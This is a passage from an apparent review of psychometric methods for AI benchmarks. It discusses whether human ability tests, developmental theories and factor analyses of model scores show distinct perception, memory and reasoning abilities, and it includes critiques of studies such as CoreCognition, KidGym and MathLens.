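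*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence by comparing models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. It used six tasks that psychologists had already validated with children, including mathematics, vocabulary, matrix puzzles and mental rotation. If the intercepts were the same for both groups, the questions that were hard for children should also have been hard for models.

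Within each task, the correlations between difficulty for children and difficulty for models were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better than models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes. Difficulty for children and models matched more closely when compared across whole tasks, especially for larger models, but even the best models agreed with children less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other.

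Floor and ceiling effects explain some of the low correlations. All the models were close to chance on mental rotation, so their preference for solid shapes may be noise. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the comparison right, which left no differences in difficulty to correlate. But Tan and colleagues found that the hardest kind of mathematics question for models was counting objects in a picture, whereas for children it was multiplication and fractions. This looks like a real difference in what the test measures, which is mostly arithmetic for children but partly vision for models.

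### The case against using human tests

In *Position* (2026, first released in 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare giving a human test to a model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. In their view, the scoring of a psychological test depends on loadings estimated in a particular population, so without evidence of measurement invariance, a model's score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's.

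Their worked example is a personality questionnaire item that asks people to rate how well the phrase "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" describes them. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in their answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6% of the variance.

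This example is not closely comparable to ability benchmarks. The 470 human responses came from different people, whereas the hundred runs came from one model and differ only because of random sampling. The human equivalent would be one person taking the test a hundred times. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputable. Their example shows that the questionnaire doesn't work for GPT-4 when used this way, but the loadings of ability tests across many models could still resemble human ones.

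Two problems found in other personality studies could also affect ability tests. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), an earlier study found that three language models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Cronbach's alpha was acceptable, but the factor structure found in people fitted the models' answers badly. The same tendency to agree could distort scores on yes-or-no benchmarks such as MME, and a high alpha wouldn't rule this out.

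Invariance can also fail between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire as particular people, given only their demographic details. Between any two models, the loadings differed significantly on 16 to 22 items. If the same is true of ability tests, a "reasoning" score could mean somewhat different things for different models, and a correlation calculated across all of them would hide this.

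### Nomological networks: deciding in advance which scores should correlate

Freiesleben accepts that a theory of human abilities may not carry over to models, but argues that researchers should start from one anyway. Suppose reasoning and working memory scores correlate at 0.6 across models. Without a prior expectation, a researcher can present this as agreement between related abilities or as evidence that they are distinct. The VisFactor paper had this problem, since it counted both high and low correlations with similar benchmarks in its favour.

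A nomological network, the web of expected relations that Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, prevents this by fixing the expectations first. Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

1. State which tasks make up the ability and how it should relate to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it represents the task well and agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
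3. Combine the task scores into ability scores, and compare their correlations across models with the stated expectations.
4. If they conflict, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

He uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as his example. Under this theory, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. He prefers to start with a human theory because readers will interpret "reasoning" as they do when it describes a person. If reasoning in models relates to other abilities differently, researchers can revise the expected relationships, but they should recognise that doing so changes what the word means.

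When theory and data conflict, Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible, but it could let researchers dismiss any evidence against the theory. They could avoid this by deciding beforehand which flaws would disqualify a benchmark, such as low reliability or scores near the ceiling. If a benchmark passes those checks and the correlations still contradict the theory, researchers should suspect the theory.

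Expecting abilities to be uncorrelated is also unrealistic for models, because developers tend to improve many at once. A better prediction would be that reasoning correlates more with working memory than with emotional intelligence.

Sühr and colleagues also recommend nomological networks, so the main disagreement is over whether to start with human abilities or look for new ones that describe how models differ. Starting with human abilities seems reasonable as long as researchers test the theory's predictions before using it to score models, but M3GIA scored models without doing those tests first.

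### CoreCognition: do later abilities depend on earlier ones?

Piaget's theory, by contrast, predicts that a model that succeeds at later abilities should already have the earlier ones. Gold didn't test this, but CoreCognition, the benchmark in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, was designed partly to do so.

CoreCognition has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, which its designers assigned to three of Piaget's four stages. They left out the preoperational stage, where Gold puts memory, because they see that stage as transitional. One of the earliest abilities to develop is object permanence, knowing that a hidden object still exists. A typical question shows a video of someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, then asks where the ball is. The last to develop are understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use.

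The team tested 230 models and collected answers from 20 people. The table gives simple averages calculated from the published scores for people and three of the better models:

| | Nine earlier abilities | Three latest abilities | Object permanence | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 87% | 88% | 92% |
| OpenAI o1 | 70% | 90% | 57% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 87% | 53% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64% | 88% | 43% | 98% |

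The models did better on the later abilities than on the earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Piaget's theory predicts. The abilities also didn't all improve together as models grew. Scores rose more on the latest abilities than on seven of the nine earlier ones, and fell on perspective-taking (working out what someone else can see).

CoreCognition would provide stronger evidence against the theory if children had answered the same questions. Adults have passed through all the stages, so their even scores can't show that children find the object permanence questions easier than the tool use questions. Tool use is also an odd choice for a stage that begins at about twelve, since toddlers already use simple tools such as spoons. However, o1 still averages 86% on the other two late-stage abilities, so the reversal doesn't depend on including tool use. *BabyVision* (2026) compares models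 directly with children at different stages of development. Even with such a comparison, the choice of tasks would be open to dispute because, as *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) notes, psychologists disagree substantially about how to measure development.

The CoreCognition paper relies more on correlations. Across models, the early abilities of object permanence, spatial understanding and continuity correlated only weakly with most later abilities, and many correlations in the benchmark were below 0.4. The paper concludes that earlier abilities don't support later ones in models as they do in people. But, as with Gold, correlations can't show whether one ability depends on another. A better test is to count the models that do well on a later ability but badly on an earlier one, and the score table contains many.

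The team also found that scores on most of the earlier abilities predicted scores on 26 other benchmarks well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the earlier abilities have little to do with more advanced skills. General ability could explain why the scores were predictive, and noise or ceiling effects could explain the weak correlations within CoreCognition, where most of the better models score above 90% on tool use.

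Some of the published scores may also be in the wrong columns. Qwen2.5-VL 72B has 29% on perspective-taking and 80% on understanding intentions, while QVQ-72B, a reasoning model from the same developer, has 83% and 31%. Six other rows have the same reversal, and no model scores between 35% and 51% on understanding intentions. If the two scores are swapped in these seven rows, and the same error affected the correlations, perspective-taking would look less closely related to later abilities than it is.

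A separate experiment tested whether the questions measure the abilities they are labelled with. It used altered versions of 45 questions, with the same wording but a picture changed to reverse the correct answer. One question shows a bridge that seems to narrow with distance. A model that understands perspective should get both versions right, while one that relies on familiar patterns will get only the original right. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, and others did the reverse. People did equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. A good score under a label such as "perceptual constancy" can therefore come from recognising a familiar kind of picture.

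### KidGym: memory for a model that can reread everything

*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces KidGym, a benchmark inspired by the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of intelligence tests for children. KidGym has 12 small games on a grid, each with three levels of difficulty. The games cover execution (carrying out instructions), perception reasoning, learning, memory and planning. Six games test one ability each, and the other six combine two.

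KidGym is only loosely based on the Wechsler scales, which don't have separate scores for execution, learning or planning. Ye and colleagues say it would be inappropriate to transfer the scales literally to models, and they redefined each ability with the help of experts in child brain science. This avoids some of the problems of using human tests unchanged, but it means decades of evidence about how the Wechsler tests relate to one another in children don't apply to KidGym.

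The definition of memory changed the most, because a child has to store what they saw and recall it later, while a model can reread the whole history of the game at every step. Ye and colleagues define a model's memory as its ability to retain what it has perceived, combine it into a coherent context and use that context in later decisions. In practice, this is much closer to using a long input than to human working memory.

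In the simplest memory game, the player sees several items and has to pick them out after they disappear. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every round right at all three levels, and GPT-5 missed one round in 300. These scores are unsurprising if the models still have access to the earlier picture.

Two pairs of games show what happens when a memory demand is added to another task. In the maze, the player collects keys to reach a diamond, and the memory version hides the diamond in one of several chests after showing where it is. In the filling game, the player picks the missing piece of a picture, and the memory version hides the picture first. These are the success rates at the easiest level:

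| | Maze | Maze with memory | Filling | Filling with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 44% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 62% | 74% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 66% | 81% | 81% |
| People | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice | 38% | 5% | 25% | 25% |

These three models did significantly worse on the memory version only in the maze, although Ye and colleagues write that all the models did so in both games. Hiding the picture made almost no difference in the filling game, so the loss in the maze probably comes from something other than remembering. The player has to match the diamond's position in one picture to a chest in another, which is a spatial problem even with both pictures in view. At the middle level, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the memory maze (49%) than on the ordinary one (18%), so the two versions must differ in other ways too.

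KidGym's perception label has a similar problem. The filling game uses pictures of nameable things, such as a goldfish, while in a puzzle game the player assembles an abstract pattern. The best model scored 83% on the easiest level of the filling game and 30% on the puzzle game, where random choice scores 25%. People scored 100% on both. VisFactor's associative memory test had a similar gap between nameable pictures and abstract figures, so whether a picture is nameable may affect models' scores more than whether a task tests perception or memory.

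The published scores allow a rough check on whether memory varies separately from perception across models. At the middle level, scores on the simple memory game correlate at about 0.9 with scores on a game that combines memory and learning, and at about 0.8 with scores on the filling game. With only 13 models, this difference is too small to show that memory is distinct from perception.

### What the theories predict, and what has been tested

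In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues built a text-only benchmark around ACT-R, a cognitive science theory of how the mind carries out tasks. They interpret ACT-R as dividing the mind into five independent modules, and treat capabilities such as retrieving facts and executing rules as separate dimensions. If the scores were also independent, stored knowledge and reasoning would be uncorrelated across models, which conflicts with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

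| Theory | Expected pattern in perception, memory and reasoning scores | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll | All correlate, but tasks of the same ability correlate more. Reasoning is close to working memory. | M3GIA's ability scores correlate, partly because they share questions. VisFactor gives partial support for some narrower factors. |
| Piaget | Later abilities require earlier ones. Scores from different stages may correlate highly. | Models in CoreCognition do better on later abilities than on earlier ones. |
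| Wechsler, as adapted in KidGym | Abilities are related but vary in strength. | KidGym's memory and perception games correlate highly across 13 models. |
| ACT-R, as Cui and colleagues interpret it | Retrieving facts and applying rules are independent. The benchmark doesn't test perception. | Knowledge and reasoning scores correlate in text benchmarks. |

The text benchmarks in the last row come from Desai and colleagues. Their correlations are evidence that the scores are not independent, but the modules behind them could still be separate, because developers could improve them together. To test for separate modules, researchers would have to change one capability within a model and see whether another stayed the same.

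None of these multimodal benchmarks tests the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory's most specific prediction, that reasoning is closely related to working memory. M3GIA leaves memory out, VisFactor has no test of memory span, and KidGym lets models reread what they are supposed to remember. A better test might give the model problems with several intermediate results without letting it write any of them down. It would then have to keep them in its internal calculations, which is closer to what a person does when repeating digits backwards.

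## One general factor or several: studies across many models

The theories in the previous section all divide ability into parts. A rival hypothesis is that benchmark tasks mostly measure one general ability, and that a model's perception, memory and reasoning scores are three noisy measurements of it. Researchers have tested this mainly by running factor analyses on the scores of language models, sometimes using thousands of models.

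These large studies used only text benchmarks, so they can show whether reasoning, knowledge and comprehension separate across models, but they can't detect a visual perception factor. The evidence from multimodal models is more limited and comes later.

### The first factor analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of text tests. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors best balanced fit and simplicity, and together explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

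The factor names fit the tasks only roughly. A test of spotting toxic comments, which the team had labelled comprehension, loaded on the reasoning factor, while two deduction tasks loaded on it only weakly. Most of the language modelling tasks were scored on how well a model predicts a text instead of on the number of right answers, so the language modelling factor may partly reflect this difference in scoring. The comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues attribute the low value to the small number of models.

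Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general factor behind them. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22 with each other. A single general factor would produce these correlations if it were almost identical to comprehension.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to sort 12 text tests in advance into fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. They took scores for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591.

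In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reports that the four planned groups didn't fit. The final structure had a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and a smaller factor that combined domain knowledge with reading and writing. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.984.

In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. Models may look more uniform than people partly because a leaderboard ranges from tiny models to very large ones. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor intelligence because it could reflect what models have been trained to do rather than an ability to solve new problems.

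### Recent studies

The general factor has been at least as strong in newer data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same construct.

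That is a fair summary of the correlations, but with a first factor this strong, parallel analysis would keep a second factor only if it explained about half of the remaining variance.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used a much broader set of tasks, giving 65 models from 26 organisations the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They left out models trained for extended reasoning. The first factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported up to three factors.

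They also tested whether the extra factors help predict a model's scores on tasks it hasn't yet taken. After seeing a model's answers to 16 questions, a method based on one ability did about as well as a method based on a general ability and several others. After 128 questions, the second method had a lower error on every task. So the smaller factors do help prediction, but measuring them takes many questions.

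Such factors can be hard to interpret. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that five principal components explained about 97% of the variance in 32 benchmarks. One component corresponded roughly to mathematics and coding, but most had no clear topic.

Hardy and colleagues made the most direct comparison between one factor and several. They fitted their six candidate structures to answers from over 4,000 models on six text benchmarks, then used two measures to test how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting. The first is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one does, where guessing would score 0.5. The second is the average error in the predicted probability.

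| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | Ranks correct above wrong | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Second-order general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The correlated bifactor structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers badly, which suggests overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor structure, which has a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. It does only slightly better than a single general factor.

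A structure with six uncorrelated factors, one for each benchmark, predicts almost as well as the bifactor structure. This isn't evidence against a general factor, because each benchmark's factor can capture a model's general level of performance on that benchmark. The six-factor structure has a poor RMSEA because the factors are in fact correlated.

Grouping questions by benchmark explained only part of what the general factor left unexplained. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well. All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

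### How scale can produce a general factor

A general factor is a pattern in the scores of many models. It can appear even if no model has a general ability, because anything that raises many scores at once will produce the same pattern. The most obvious candidate is scale, since larger models, trained with more computation on more data, tend to do better at almost everything.

If scale is the only thing connecting two tasks, the correlation between their scores equals the product of each task's correlation with scale. Two tasks that each correlate at 0.8 with scale would correlate at 0.64 with each other, even if models handled them in completely different ways.

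Burnell and colleagues report how each of their factors correlates with the logarithm of model size: 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. From these figures one can calculate how the factors would correlate among models of equal size:

| Pair of factors | All models | Size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
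| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Most of the overlap disappears. Each of these numbers is very uncertain because there are only 29 models, but together they suggest that size accounts for much of the general factor in this sample.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar link in their far larger sample. The general factor rose by about one unit with a tenfold increase in parameters, and this relationship was very stable. Four of the six benchmark-specific factors barely changed with size. The main exception was the MMLU-Pro factor, which rose by about half a unit. MMLU-Pro depends heavily on knowledge.

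Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, because a small recent model can outperform a large old one. Release date is therefore another common cause, as a proxy for better data and training methods. Models also share training data, and developers copy one another's techniques. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variance in model scores, while model architecture explained 4%. They interpret this as the effect of unrecorded choices about data, computation and tuning.

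The language model at the core of a multimodal model is another common cause of its scores on different benchmarks. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* presents a formula that predicts a multimodal model's visual scores from the text scores of its language model before any training on images and the amount of multimodal training data. The formula uses text scores instead of parameter counts because models of the same size can have very different training histories. If a better language model raises scores on both perception and reasoning questions, the two sets of scores will correlate even if perception and reasoning are separate abilities.

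Other changes go with better scores on some tasks and worse scores on others. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that models with a chat format or instruction tuning did much better on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Tuned models also differ from untuned ones in other ways, so neither comparison shows that tuning caused these differences. But if all the tasks measured one ability, tuned models shouldn't do better on some and worse on others.

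### Separating scale from ability: the structured capabilities model

Kearns built a statistical model to separate the effect of size from abilities and from measurement error. He used 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult text problems such as detecting sarcasm, reading tables and tracking shuffled objects. The structured capabilities model has two layers:

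- ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder
- transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

The error term covers quirks of individual tasks, such as odd wording, so they don't count as ability. The remainder is the part of an ability that model size doesn't predict, so size can raise an ability without being the same thing.

Kearns transforms the scores because accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line. The transformation is essentially log[(score − guessing rate)/(1 − score)], which stretches out differences near the ceiling that raw scores compress. With a guessing rate of zero, going from 50% to 90% counts as 2.2 units and going from 90% to 99% as 2.4.

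He first checked how much model size explains on its own, and found that it accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3, which is still about half of the total variance. For size alone to produce an average correlation of 0.64, it would have to explain about 64% of the variance in a typical task, more than it does in any of the 19. So size explains only part of the general factor. Better training could account for some of the rest.

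Kearns goes further and concludes that the one dominant factor in the raw scores was an illusion caused by model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, that factor accounted for 72% of the variance that tasks share. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

His own results don't support this. He also fitted a version with transformed scores but no size term, and its three largest factors had variance shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with the size term. Adding size therefore didn't break up the dominant factor. The transformation may have done so, or the software may have rotated the factors differently, which can change their shares of variance in an exploratory analysis.

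The fit statistics are mixed too. With transformed scores, adding model size slightly worsened the CFI (from 0.984 to 0.978) and worsened the RMSEA. It improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which balance fit against complexity, but that improvement mainly reflects the undisputed fact that a model's size helps to predict its scores.

Kearns then hid one task at a time, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how that task relates to the abilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. These are the average squared errors:

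| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured capabilities model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because it shows that an AI model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about it that its size doesn't.

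Model size explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in the three main abilities, which leaves about half unexplained. Kearns finds that the first ability, which involves counting and simple parsing, appears in fairly small models. The second involves sarcasm and everyday causes and appears in larger models. The third, tracking changes over many steps, appears mostly in the largest. These could be different abilities, or the tasks may group together only because they are equally hard and so become solvable at similar model sizes.

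### Why studies find different numbers of factors

| Study | Models | Scores analysed | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Up to 3 |

Some of the variation comes from the rules for counting factors. The rules Maimon and colleagues used, for example, tend to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. The choice of tasks and models also matters.

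A study can find a factor only if several of its tasks share it. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM includes several language modelling tasks, and they would not have found it without them. Maimon and colleagues' 44 tasks were more varied, including legal documents, ethical judgements and long texts, so small factors had more opportunities to appear.

The way researchers group tasks also affects how well a model of abilities fits the scores. Han, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested 88 open models on 54 text tasks in *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？* ("Does the intelligence of language models have the same structure as that of humans?"). A grouping based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence fitted very badly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.46. A grouping derived from the scores themselves fitted better, with a CFI of 0.76.

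Most of the 54 tasks were parts of two large benchmarks, and the models couldn't solve many of them at all. When Han and colleagues replaced these parts with one average per benchmark, leaving eight scores, a three-factor structure had a CFI of 0.98. They interpret the factors as specialist knowledge, reasoning, and common sense. Averaging removed a lot of noise, but it also made the structure much easier to fit. The RMSEA was still 0.112, well above the usual limit, and the researchers tested the structure on the same 88 models they had used to find it.

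Krumdick and colleagues note that most of the thousands of models on the public leaderboard are adapted from a few base models. Treating them as independent makes small factors look more certain than they are. With 19 tasks, the fifth eigenvalue from random data averages about 1.06 for 4,395 independent models but about 1.3 for 100. Kearns's fifth factor might not have passed the higher threshold of about 1.3.

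Model families can also create factors. Suppose two mathematics tests are unrelated within every family, but a fifth of the models belong to a family with special mathematics training that raises both scores by two standard deviations. The tests will correlate at 0.39 across all models. An analyst might attribute this correlation to a mathematical ability, but it reflects the difference between one developer's models and everyone else's.

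Removing near-duplicates is sensible but may not be enough. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that their general factor wasn't due to close copies. But they selected the 591 models by comparing names and parameter counts, so two models with different names could still share a base model.

A model that has seen test questions during training (contamination) can score well without having the ability being tested. If a fifth of the models had seen one benchmark's questions, scores on its parts would correlate for the same reason as scores on the two mathematics tests. If the same models had seen questions from many benchmarks, the general factor would instead explain more of the variation in scores. Factor analysis can't distinguish either case from a real ability.

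### Evidence from multimodal models

There are few comparable factor analyses of multimodal models, but published correlations put a lower limit on the strength of the general factor. If k tasks have an average correlation of r with one another, the first principal component explains at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, because a plain average of the tasks explains that much.

The 13 document tasks that Gabburo and colleagues tested have an average correlation of 0.66, which means that the first component explains at least 69% of the variance. Navasardyan and Davtyan's 12 visual and spatial benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.487, so the first component explains at least 53%. The general factor is therefore about as strong in document tasks as in the text studies, and it may be somewhat weaker in visual and spatial tasks.

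A single general factor could explain why the average correlation between tasks fell to 0.09 after Gabburo and colleagues controlled for overall quality. They take the fall as a sign that the tasks are largely independent, but if 13 tasks shared only one factor and correlated at 0.66, controlling for a model's average on the other 11 tasks would leave a correlation of about 0.08 between any two. The evidence for further abilities is in the exceptions, such as the related tasks that stayed correlated.

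The visual and spatial benchmarks provide better evidence of additional factors. With general ability removed, the correlations between their scores still averaged 0.250 in absolute value, compared with about 0.11 for unrelated scores from 51 models. But the strongest correlations were between benchmarks with similar tasks or answer formats, which suggests narrow skills more than a broad perception factor.

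Haznitrama and colleagues found a hint that visual puzzles measure something different from general ability. They gave ten multimodal models three tests adapted from psychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. The picture version of one test, Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with that average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles.

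Ten models are far too few to establish a separate factor. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and only six models had scores on ARC-AGI 2. Huang and colleagues also report near-zero and negative correlations between VisFactor and some other visual benchmarks, which would count against a general factor too if they held up in a larger set of models.

### Consequences for perception, memory and reasoning labels

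When one factor explains most of the variance, a model's perception score mainly reflects how good the model is overall. A model that beats another by ten points on perception may be ahead by ten points on everything, so the gap alone doesn't show that its vision is especially good. Comparing each ability score with the score predicted from the model's overall level would be more informative, provided each ability has enough questions to make the difference reliable.

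A strong general factor doesn't show that the labels are wrong. In the made-up six-task example, perception and reasoning were distinct even though the first component was about as strong as in these studies.

The text studies provide the most evidence about reasoning, but their results conflict. Burnell et al. and Han et al. each found a factor resembling reasoning. Ilić and Gignac could not separate reasoning as they had planned, and Haznitrama et al. found only one factor.

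For memory, the answer depends on whether the term means stored knowledge or working memory. Hardy and colleagues found that the MMLU-Pro factor grows with model size, while the factors for two reasoning benchmarks hardly do. This suggests that stored knowledge and reasoning have partly different causes, but the evidence is limited because each factor comes from a single benchmark and may reflect that benchmark's format as well as its subject. The studies provide almost no evidence about working memory. Ilić and Gignac point out that there is no standard test of memory span for language models. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a spatial working memory test, but they gave models the full history of their moves, so the models did not need to remember them.

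Researchers could apply Hardy and colleagues' checks to multimodal scores by adding perception, memory and reasoning factors to a general factor and predicting the scores of new model families. If the real ability labels predicted those scores no better than shuffled labels, reporting a single score would lose little information.

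## Giving models the same problem with and without the image

Correlations compare models with one another, so they give only indirect evidence on whether abilities are separate within one model. Researchers can test this more directly by keeping the model and the problem the same and changing what the model has to do, for example by replacing a diagram with a full description of it.

*What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on geometry problems with and without the diagram. Its benchmark, MathLens, has 926 problems from an existing collection in which every problem comes with a list of formal facts, such as which points lie on a line or which angle measures 50 degrees. Software turns each list into a diagram, a written description and a set of short questions about single facts. The diagram and the description contain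 the same information, so a model that can use the description but not the diagram must have trouble with something specific to the diagram.

### One geometry problem in three forms

One of the problems involves a circle with centre D and points A, B and C on its edge. The arc from B to C measures 170 degrees, and the model has to find angle CAB. The answer is 85 degrees, because an angle at the edge of a circle is half the arc it faces. MathLens tests such a problem in three forms:

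- *Reading a fact.* The model sees the diagram and answers a two-choice question about it, such as which of two sets of points lies on the circle.
- *Solving from text.* The model gets a description of every fact in the diagram and works out angle CAB without a picture.
- *Solving from the image.* The model gets the diagram and has to find angle CAB. The question leaves out every fact that the diagram shows.

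Qwen2.5-VL 72B got this problem wrong when given the image. It read the 170 degrees correctly, but subtracted it from 180 and halved the result, giving 5 degrees. VL-Rethinker 72B, a further-trained version of the same model, gave the right answer.

Chung and colleagues sort errors on the image form by how the model does on the other two forms. They count a perception error when the model solves the problem from text but misreads the facts, and a reasoning error when it reads the facts but can't solve the problem from text. Some models do both correctly and still fail the image form. Chung and colleagues called these failures "integration" errors in the first version of the paper and "multimodal-specific" errors in a later one. The later name is safer because the category contains whatever failures the other tests don't explain.

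Some of it could still be perception. The short questions cover every fact the formal solution needs, but each one specifies what to look for and offers two possible answers. To solve the whole problem, the model has to find those facts unprompted.

### Failing the whole after passing both parts

Chung and colleagues found that these leftover failures became the main kind of error once training had improved the two parts. The published accuracies give a rough idea of how many there could be. OpenAI's o3 solved 74.5% of the problems from text and 61.4% from the image, so it solved at least 13% of the problems from the text but not from the image. The same calculation gives at least 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4, both with extended reasoning on.

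These figures include misread facts as well as leftover failures. O3 answered about 96% of the single-fact questions correctly, averaged over ten kinds of fact. Each problem has about seven facts, so o3 could still misread at least one fact in a quarter of the problems. Misreading alone could therefore explain its 13%.

A growing number of leftover failures also doesn't mean that models are getting worse at combining the parts. Only a problem on which the model passes both parts can count as one, and training makes such problems more common. In this made-up example, the model's chance of failing the whole after passing both parts stays at 30%:

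| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all the facts | 40% | 80% |
| Solves the problem from text | 50% | 70% |
| Does both, if the two are unrelated | 20% | 56% |
| Does both but fails the image form | 6% | 17% |

Leftover failures nearly triple even though the model combines the parts just as well as before. It is more useful to measure the failure rate among problems where the model succeeds at both parts.

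### Which training moved which ability

Six of the model families that Chung and colleagues tested start from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and differ in later training. Some developers trained it to imitate worked solutions to either image or text-only problems. All the developers used reinforcement learning on problems with images, rewarding the model for correct answers. The last column below is a simple average over ten kinds of fact, where guessing would score 50%.

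| Model and stage of training | Solves from text | Solves from image | Reads single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (starting point) | 39% | 33% | 64% |
| VL-Rethinker: rewards only | 41% | 36% | 67% |
| R1-ShareVL: rewards only | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| R1-Onevision: image solutions | 37% | 30% | 59% |
| R1-Onevision: then rewards | 36% | 32% | 64% |
| Vision-R1: image solutions | 35% | 27% | 62% |
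| Vision-R1: then rewards | 49% | 36% | 68% |
| Revisual-R1: text solutions | 62% | 39% | 70% |
| Revisual-R1: then rewards | 64% | 46% | 77% |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner: text solutions | 66% | 39% | 73% |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner: then rewards | 70% | 44% | 76% |

Training on text solutions raised the two models' accuracy on the text form by 23 and 27 points, but on the image form by only about 6. Training with rewards then raised Revisual-R1's accuracy by 1.5 points on the text form and 6.6 on the image form, while Open-Vision-Reasoner gained similar amounts on both. With 926 problems, a change of less than about three points could be chance.

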